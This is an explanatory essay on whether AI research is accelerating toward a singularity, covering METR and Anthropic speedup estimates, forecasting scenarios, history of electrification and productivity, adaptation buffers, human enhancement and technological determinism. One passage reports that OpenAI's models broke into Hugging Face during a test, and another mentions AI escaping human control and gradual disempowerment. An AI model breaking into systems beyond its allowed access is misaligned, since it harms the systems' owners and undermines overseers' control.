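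If every company released each model six months after finishing it, the public index would be six months behind but would rise just as steeply. Secrecy would make the index look too flat only if the delay were growing, or if progress had sped up so recently that the faster models hadn't come out yet. Both are possible here. But the estimate was already 1.7 without the newest models, so those models can explain only a small part of the gap between Anthropic's index and Epoch's.

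The gap may come mostly from comparing one company with the whole field. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company. Suppose the best score rises by 15 points in a year, and a company that began 10 points behind catches up. Its own score has risen by 25 points, or 1.7 times as much, even though the best score rose no faster than before. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would fit this explanation. If it is correct, part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up, which can't continue once a company leads.

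Growth in METR's other well-known measure, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, sped up earlier. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's update of January 2026, that length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. On this account, a new training method could raise the growth rate for a couple of years without AI contributing to its own improvement.

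In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the trend depends on METR's estimates of how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long a job one could safely give it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded from METR's tests of public models that abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, so the trend is also becoming harder to follow.

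### How much faster people think they work

The most dramatic figures are employees' own estimates. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The AI safety group Redwood Research had already asked, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, how Anthropic worded an earlier survey and how long people spent answering it.

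METR ran a more careful survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. METR asked about speed and value separately, because AI can save a lot of time on work that hardly matters. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken far longer but isn't important to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about the value of their work in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

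Even these lower figures may be too high. In a METR study from early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the new survey, perhaps because they knew about that result. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

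Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done. His calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before AI wrote most of it, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

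### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra assumed that AI had doubled Anthropic's overall progress and worked backward to how much it must be speeding up the researchers.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup has to come from algorithms. If each used to provide half of the progress, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to provide two thirds, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

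Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important. With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, the speed of progress then grows with the square root of labour, so four times as much labour makes progress twice as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Allowing for this, she estimates a labour speedup of roughly tenfold, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company.

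She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. The agreement means little, because the polls are weak evidence and her figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times as much labour if labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 21 times as much if the weight were 0.3.

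Her calculation bears on the dispute about compute. In the most pessimistic case in the table on labour and compute, automated research could never go more than twice as fast with a fixed number of chips. If algorithms at Anthropic are improving 2.5 times as fast, that case is wrong, unless the company has also given its researchers many more chips for experiments.

Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because METR's data show only that Anthropic sped up once. They don't show how much harder the next improvement will be to find, so we can't infer from them whether the acceleration will compound.

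### How "AI 2027" has held up

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Forecasters have compared events with it since, and in late 2026 they disagreed about whether events were ahead of or behind the scenario.

Mowshowitz thinks METR's doubling means events are several months ahead of the scenario. Many forecasters had expected a smaller speedup. He reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

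In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the "AI 2027" scenario with the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly than the scenario implies. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable detail.

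Both comparisons may be accurate, since Mowshowitz's concerns the pace of progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic and Naam's concerns the length of real jobs at OpenAI. In the scenario, research speeds up as AI learns to do longer jobs by itself, but Anthropic seems to have achieved much of its speedup with AI that mostly assists people. Research may therefore have sped up as fast as in the scenario while AI's ability to work alone, which was supposed to cause the speedup, fell behind. That is a reason to doubt that the later stages will arrive on schedule, since they require AI that can do the research alone.

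### The same past with different futures

Suppose an index of AI rises by 15 points in one year and 30 in the next, roughly the doubling that METR found. Here are four ways it might continue:

| What happens next | Rise in the third year | Rise in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays at its new level | 30 | 30 |
| The rate keeps rising, but by half as much each year | 37.5 | 41.25 |
| The rate doubles every year | 60 | 120 |
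| The rate doubles again at once, then after six months, three months and so on | infinite | – |

We would expect the first path if a new training method, or a single round of better tools, had raised the pace once. On the second, AI helps with its own improvement, but less each time, and the rate never goes above 45 points a year. The third path is dramatic, but the index is still finite on every date. Only the fourth is a singularity, because the index gains 30 points in the first six months, another 30 in the next three, and so on, passing every limit within the year.

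All four paths are the same for the first two years, so no analysis of those years can tell them apart. A longer record would rule out some paths but still couldn't show whether a singularity will happen, because by Ord's theorem that depends on the sum of all future rounds. Even ten years of rising growth rates could be followed by a ceiling.

Better measurements could help predict whether the third year will look more like the first row or the third row, which is what matters to most people.

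### Measurements that could tell the paths apart

Some popular measures could mislead people even if they were accurate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The total grew faster even without OpenAI or Anthropic speeding up, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI, and became a larger part of the total.

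The generation times that Ord wants laboratories to report would be more informative. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, but this doesn't show that generation times are getting shorter. Showing that would require comparable dates for earlier models and a way to tell a new generation from a variant of the last one.

It would help even more to know how much progress each extra unit of research effort brings. If a company doubled the work its AI researchers did while using the same number of chips for experiments, and algorithms then improved much faster for several generations in a row, that would be strong evidence for a runaway loop. If each doubling of effort brought less progress than the last, a gradual path would be more likely, even if the company were currently improving its models very quickly.

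Experiments could also replace some of the guesswork about productivity. METR suggests taking AI tools away from randomly chosen survey participants for a month. A company could do this with whole teams and compare their results with those of teams that kept the tools, which would measure AI's contribution much better than a poll. The company would have to repeat the experiment with each new model to find out whether that contribution was growing.

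Outsiders could make some of these checks without the companies' help. In an August note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to examine whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But the companies hold the figures on research effort and compute. In November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace within weeks. That analysis probably won't include the numbers outsiders would need to work out where the loop is heading, because the company regards the exact causes of its speedup as too sensitive to share.

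## Can people and institutions adapt quickly enough?

How quickly people can adjust would partly determine how much any of these paths disrupts their lives. Societies adjust by changing laws and workplaces, and individuals by changing habits. Some writers also expect people to alter their bodies and brains to keep pace with machines.

### Cultural lag and future shock

The American sociologist William Ogburn described the problem for societies in *Social Change* (1922). Inventions usually change material culture, such as tools and machines, first. The laws, customs and institutions people use to manage it change later, and Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag". In one of his examples, factory machines were injuring many American workers by about 1870, but most states passed workers' compensation laws only in the 1910s. Until then, an injured worker usually had to sue the employer and prove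 negligence.

Some of that delay came from a lack of will, since Germany had introduced accident insurance in 1884 and American lawmakers had a working model for decades before they used it. The lag matters more when inventions come faster. A society that needs forty years to adjust to a major invention catches up each time if a new one arrives every fifty years, but if one arrives every ten, it is always adjusting to about four at once.

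In his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler described the same problem in individuals, using the title phrase for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He relied partly on research by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who assigned points to events such as a divorce or a new job and found that people with high totals fell ill more often. But a divorce is a very different kind of change from new software at work. Personal computers, the internet and smartphones have all arrived since 1970 without the mass breakdown Toffler feared. People can evidently adapt to more change than he thought, but we can't infer from this how they would cope with change ten times as fast.

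### Why electric factories took forty years

Economists often cite the electric motor as an example of slow adaptation. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), manufacturers probably first used one to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Edison began selling electric power. The economic historian Paul David later made the episode famous by comparing it with the slow arrival of benefits from computers. David (1990) notes that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light and that motors supplied very little of the power in factories.

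| Year | Electric motors' share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building along the ceiling. Belts carried power from this shaft to smaller shafts, and then to the machines. Everything turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Workers had to arrange the machines in rows under the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

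At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. Later, owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners then no longer needed the heavy shafts and could build light, single-storey factories with the machines in the order the work required. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

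David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured the effect on total factor productivity, the output factories get from a given amount of labour and capital. It had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. In Kendrick's figures, which Devine reproduces, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years.

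Owners often had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and scrapping them would have been expensive. Power from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, once legal changes had freed them from most town-by-town regulation. After mass immigration from Europe ended, hourly wages rose 50 to 70 percent faster than prices within about a decade, which made reorganising the work more worthwhile. Tim Harford suggests in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* that many owners also struggled to imagine a factory in which everything was different.

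*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, finds that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those who didn't. Average wages rose too, but skilled workers gained more than others, and labour's share of income fell.

A factory owner in 1900 who fully understood electricity might still have kept his steam engine, and a better electric motor wouldn't have changed his mind. AI might spread faster than electricity did because much of it runs over the internet on computers that firms already own. A bank can adopt AI without replacing its head office, though it may have to rewrite most of its procedures.

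### The dip before the gain

Reorganisation costs money before it brings benefits, so a new technology may at first appear to make an economy less productive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute this to how statisticians count investment. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a week. The firm moves 20 of them to redesigning procedures and training colleagues, and output falls to 80. Measured productivity drops by 20 percent, because statisticians count those 20 people's work as an input but don't count the new procedures as output. When the redesign is finished, all 100 return to production and make 130 units a week. Measured productivity has now risen 62.5 percent from its low point, although the new method is only 30 percent better than the old one.

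The dip and recovery look like a J on a graph. After correcting for such hidden investment in computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures. The working-paper version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) found that AI's effect was still small but growing.

The losses can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census data on factories from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first, while unfinished goods piled up, managers bought robots and the workforce shrank. Early adopters that survived the initial losses grew faster later on, but an average of only the survivors makes adoption look safer than it was.

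Brynjolfsson thinks the US economy has now reached the rising part of the productivity J-curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his claim in February. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm.

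CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against reading too much into productivity figures. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes the US government's official budget forecasts, assumed for the first time that AI would raise output per worker. If the extra growth doesn't come, policies that rely on it will cost more than expected. In May, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reported that the benefit to individual workers still wasn't showing up in the wider economy.

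One good year is weak evidence. The J-curve is also hard to test at this stage, because its supporters can attribute poor figures to the dip and good ones to the recovery.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have based a general forecast on this history. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" appeared in April 2025, two weeks after "AI 2027". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes its claim that AI's transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades". By "normal" they mean that AI will change society greatly, in the way electricity did.

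They separate invention, application and diffusion, and divide diffusion into early adoption and deeper adaptation. For example, a laboratory invents a language model, a company builds a code editor around it, and some people start making simple apps with the editor. Much later, firms may reorganise because anyone can have software made to order. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model eases only some of those limits.

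In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities grow quickly, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. They stress that they aren't predicting that AI will stop improving. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Competition can also cancel out gains. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write ten times as many motions, the case won't end any sooner.

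Their essay is partly a recommendation. They think AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so institutions have many chances to intervene.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people cite as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that curious people will try any app everybody is talking about, and that ChatGPT took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Growth then picked up again, and in October 2025 Altman said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

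A count of users also doesn't show how much they use it. Narayanan's slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give figures suggesting that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as evidence of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. OpenAI had increased use without users having to learn anything new, which steam-engine makers could never have done with factory owners.

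Businesses are adopting AI more slowly. According to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026 on the same Census question. At that rate, six percentage points a year, the share would reach 80 percent in just under ten years. Growth might speed up, since adoption often goes fastest in the middle. Figures from different surveys aren't comparable, though. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8 percent of US manufacturing plants already reported some use of AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

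Electricity's share of mechanical power in factories grew by only a little over two percentage points a year between 1899 and 1919. The AI figures measure something very different, because they count a firm as a user even if only one employee uses AI a little. Measured by working hours, AI was roughly where electricity had been in 1899.

### When AI does the adapting, or doesn't need to spread

A sufficiently able AI could help reorganise the workplace that adopts it, which an electric motor couldn't do. It could study how an insurance office handles claims, propose a better arrangement, write the software and teach the staff to use it. If it did most of that work, a reorganisation that used to take five years might take one. Competitors could also start without old procedures to replace, as some manufacturers in the 1920s built new electric factories instead of converting old ones.

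Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better AI will remove the obstacles that lie outside the technology. If the law requires a doctor to sign prescriptions, those written by a better program will still need a doctor's signature. Lawmakers may come under great pressure to change the law if foreign competitors have no such rule. Even so, AI can't settle a conflict between a hospital and a trade union just by working out a good compromise, because both sides have to accept it.

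Some workplaces have far fewer obstacles to adopting AI than hospitals do. The typical OpenAI researcher went from hardly using agents to relying on them heavily within eight months, a much faster change than the national figures show. A feedback loop in AI research would begin at this kind of company, and it wouldn't require adoption in fields such as dentistry or local government.

AI can also do harm before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, which is hard to reconcile with the view that risks arise only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that stronger security around the test would have prevented the break-in. If so, institutions would also need to intervene during development.

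*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. An intelligence explosion could also look gradual for most of its course. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The history they cite is useful for predicting how soon an average firm will change, but much less useful for predicting what a few laboratories or governments could do with a system that nobody else has.

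### The time between the first model and the cheap one

A dangerous new AI ability usually takes time to spread, and society can use that time to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she defines it as the time between when the first models gain an ability and when widely available models gain it too.

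The gap exists because a new ability is very expensive at first but quickly becomes cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model. Training it in 2020 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, training that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in six years. The gap can be much shorter if a company publishes a trained model, because others then don't have to pay to train their own. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

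She therefore thinks governments can't keep a given ability away from terrorists indefinitely. She imagines a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly and were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

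Bernardi and colleagues suggest a way to plan how to use a buffer. They divide the path to harm into five stages: an ability is developed, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the first harm occurs, and the wider impact follows. Companies and governments can try to stop the first two stages by withholding models or adding safeguards. Adaptation deals with the later stages. *Avoidance* makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, *defence* stops it from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the damage if it does succeed. Societies have to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and checking whether those responses work.

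Suppose a laboratory finds in January that its newest model can break into the control systems of water utilities, and a free model will be able to do the same in October. The laboratory warns the government and the maker of the control software. The maker uses the new model to find the flaws and has repairs ready by April. In the meantime, utilities take their controls off the public internet where they can (avoidance) and practise running the pumps by hand in case an attack gets through (remedy). When the repairs are ready, utilities start installing them (defence). Large utilities finish by June, but many small towns share a few technicians, who can't reach the last towns until the following February, so those towns are exposed for four months after the free model appears.

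Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer, and either could protect these towns. The developer of the free model could delay its release by four months, or forecasters could warn the previous September that the ability was coming. She thinks forecasts have already been good enough in one case. By early 2025, OpenAI was reporting that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, which in her view meant the buffer had begun.

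If AI progress were twice as fast, the free model would arrive in mid-May. Better AI might have cut the time needed to write the repairs from three months to a week, but the technicians would still have to visit the towns, and they might face a second new threat before they had finished with the first. Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several such threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval.

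Her argument applies to people who misuse AI, and she is less hopeful about using the same approach against AI that escapes human control. There would be no buffer if the first model with a dangerous ability also used it.

### Getting used to AI and keeping a say

People can get used to a new technology very quickly. Altman emphasizes this in "The Gentle Singularity", where he says wonders soon become routine. But people can be completely used to a system they no longer influence.

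People have less time to get used to a new AI feature than they had with the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but later decided that it had a real cause. In the 1990s, a family might have heard about the internet, tried it at work and waited a few years for computers to get cheaper, so they had some practice by the time they bought one. A new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people on the same day, and each of them has to decide whether to use it. These decisions come faster even if most people decline and their lives hardly change.

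People can get used to a system even as they lose influence over its decisions. Imagine an official who decides applications for disability benefits. She used to handle 40 a day and spend 12 minutes on each. Her department then installs an AI system that prepares 4,000 decisions a day for her approval, which leaves her about seven seconds for each. After six months she finds this normal and even pleasant. She still signs every decision, but she can't catch most of the mistakes. If she rejected many recommendations, a backlog would build up and her manager would ask why.

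Bernardi and colleagues describe the same process on a larger scale. An institution may hand decisions to AI because it appears cheaper or better, without anyone intending harm. The AI's records then become too difficult for people to check, so the institution buys another AI to check them. The official's department might do this too, and then nobody there could say why an applicant had been refused. Some researchers call this process gradual disempowerment when it happens across society.

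The remedies they list include limits on automation in high-stakes work, human approval of important decisions, protection for whistleblowers, and agencies with the power to remove a harmful AI from its role. The benefits office shows why human approval can be nearly worthless on its own. A useful rule would also need to give the official enough time for each case, the authority to refuse, and colleagues who could do the work if the department switched the system off.

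Habituation may even make such rules less likely, because people rarely campaign against something they are comfortable with. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Governments could still reduce smoking after that delay, but it might be much harder to take decisions back from AI once the people who knew how to make them had retired.

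### Merging with machines to keep pace

If machines become too fast for people, one response would be to make people faster. In his 1993 essay, Vinge suggested that amplifying human intelligence might be an easier route to superhuman minds than building them from scratch, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He wanted researchers to try combining human intuition with computer calculation, for example in teams that played chess. But he didn't think this route was necessarily safer. People have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, and he feared that the first amplified individuals would become a sinister elite.

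Most amplification so far has used screens and keyboards. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals directly from the brain, are still in small medical trials. Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024 and said two years later that 21 people had joined its trials. Many of them are paralysed and use the implant to control a computer. In late 2025, US regulators allowed another company, Paradromics, to begin a trial of an implant for restoring speech. These trials aim to restore lost abilities, and a device that does this well may still offer nothing to a healthy person.

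*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), by Francis Willett and colleagues, describes a woman with the disease ALS whose brain implant turned her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. That was a remarkable result for someone who could no longer speak intelligibly, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person can already send words to a computer faster by talking to it.

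A better brain-computer connection might not help much, because the brain itself may be the bottleneck. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, even in skilled tasks such as fast typing. If that is right, most of the capacity of a connection that could carry a million times as much would go unused. An implant might get around this limit by doing part of the thinking inside the brain, but nobody knows how to build such an implant.

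Medical devices also improve much more slowly than software. While Neuralink went from one participant to 21, the tasks that AI could complete in METR's tests lengthened from minutes to hours. Implant designers have to wait months or years to learn whether a device causes infections or stops working, and patients can't have brain surgery every time a new implant comes out. In Ord's terms, enhancement has a long minimum generation time. AI could help design better implants, but researchers would still need years to observe their long-term effects on the brain.

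Kurzweil expects to overcome these limits with machines small enough to enter the brain through its blood vessels. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that they will connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s, so that everyone can keep gaining intelligence along with the machines. However, only the artificial part of such a mind would keep growing. If the two parts began equal and the artificial one doubled every year, the biological part would supply about 0.1 percent of the total after ten years. The person might still feel in charge, much as the benefits official does, but it is unclear how much the original brain would decide.

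In his 2010 paper, Chalmers thought people could keep up with superintelligent machines only by becoming superintelligent themselves, which in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological brain altogether. The usual proposal is uploading, in which a computer runs a detailed simulation of someone's brain. Uploading might destroy the original brain, if scientists have to slice it up to scan it, or it might leave the original person alive beside the copy. The second case makes it hard to believe that an upload is the same person, because the original is still alive and would presumably not want to die.

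Chalmers considered gradual uploading the safest way to upload a mind. Surgeons would replace perhaps 1 percent of the brain at a time with electronic parts that did the same job. If consciousness disappeared, either one small replacement would have to extinguish it suddenly, or consciousness would have to fade while the person kept behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed. He found both unlikely. He also argued that someone who survives each small replacement survives the whole series. Critics can answer that small changes add up, as they do when a heap of sand loses one grain after another, so a person might be lost even though no single operation caused the loss.

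Nobody is close to being able to upload a human mind. In 2024, scientists published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has some 86 billion, and a map of the connections isn't yet a working simulation. A superintelligent AI might develop uploading much faster than people could, but by then the transition people had hoped to keep up with would already have happened.

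## Is the singularity something that happens to humanity or something people decide?

If people can't speed themselves up enough to keep pace with machines, they could try to slow the machines down or decline to build them. Many writers doubt that anyone has this option. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, and that societies adjust to it much more than they direct it. If that is true of AI, the singularity will happen to humanity whatever most people want. Critics of determinism reply that people decide to take every step towards the singularity.

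### Ellul, Kelly and simultaneous invention

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul set out a gloomy form of determinism in *La Technique* (1954), published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant every method people adopt for its efficiency, including office procedures and advertising as well as machines. *Technological Pessimism* quotes his central claim: "Technique has become autonomous." *Ellul and Technique* summarizes his view that technical progress augments itself, tends to accelerate and has no limits, and that the parts of the system are so closely linked that changing one changes the others. For example, a hospital that buys a scanner then needs specialists to run it and software to store the images. The hospital could refuse the scanner but might lose patients to one that has it.

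Robert Watson-Watt, a Scottish pioneer of radar, found Ellul's claim bookish. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, repeats his quip that Ellul had been brought up "mainly on a diet of printed paper". The claim is also hard to test because it concerns technique as a whole. Ellul could accept any number of examples of people controlling a single technology without giving it up.

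Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, offers a more optimistic version with more evidence. In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) argues that several people usually make the same invention at about the same time. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept nuclear scientists from copying one another. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States still found the same formula, which was essential for making a nuclear bomb. But only two used it in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb. Kelly concludes that the general type of an invention is inevitable once its time has come, but its specific form is not.

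Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who counted how many people had independently made each of 1,546 discoveries and inventions. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly takes this to mean that who finds what is essentially random. But a Poisson distribution also implies that some possible discoveries have no finder. If each had one finder on average, 37 percent would have none, 37 percent would have one and 26 percent would have two or more. With an average of five finders, fewer than 1 percent would have none. Thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for superintelligence, so if it is possible, it is much more likely to be found than a typical invention. However, the number of people looking depends on what companies and governments choose to fund.

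In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly separates two meanings of "inevitable". An invention may be inevitable in the sense that somebody will eventually build it, or in the stronger sense that it will dominate its field whatever billions of people choose. AT&T showed a working Picturephone in 1964, but the service had only about 500 paying subscribers at its peak. Superintelligence might change the world even if it is inevitable only in the first sense, because a single system could be enough.

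### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated the idea of inevitability more precisely. According to his technological completion conjecture, if scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research funding can change the order in which capabilities arrive. But even if nobody pursues one directly, general progress will eventually make it so easy to obtain that a tiny effort is enough.

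This reasoning applies well to AI, because the cost of the same AI work keeps falling. As in Toner's comparison with uranium, a treaty that at first required monitoring a dozen companies would eventually require monitoring almost everyone, unless it also slowed the progress of chips and algorithms.

The conjecture gives no dates, so superintelligence would satisfy it equally well in 2030 or 2600. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean people will use it in a particular way, or use it at all. He also says the conjecture could be false if a possible technology were too difficult to develop however long people worked on it, or if people never developed it although they could, even while other research continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming what they need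 to show.

In his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom considers the possibility that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation by default. He doesn't conclude that people should give up, but he thinks a general ability to prevent this devastation would require far more preventive policing and global governance than exist now.

### Mechanize and its critics

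The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, apply determinism to AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, they argue, but the water will reach the valley floor. They expect civilisation to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides now.

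Like Kelly, they cite simultaneous invention as evidence. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. They also point out that isolated societies often develop alike. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had been separate from his own for over 10,000 years but had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Their most recent example is GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

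Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, calls this view "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. In *Technocalvinism*, he replies that the Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on toys but never used it for transport. He argues that a lack of draught animals can't fully explain this, because people can push carts themselves.

His more important objection is that the founders first say that technologies appear soon after their prerequisites do, but later say this only of technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages. If a technology arrives late, they can always answer that its advantage must have been small, so no example could prove them wrong.

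They could avoid this problem by judging the advantage beforehand, as they do for full automation. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room he is in, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any workers. This is a good reason to expect companies to want such robots, but it doesn't rule out a law that could hold those companies back. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that societies can give up one with such large advantages.

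Drago thinks people can also change which technology has the advantage. Fossil fuels had no good substitute until governments and investors supported renewable energy while it couldn't yet compete. He hopes for something similar with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. This would be harder, because a solar panel only has to produce the same electricity as a coal plant, while a worker with an AI assistant has to compete with an AI that needs no worker.

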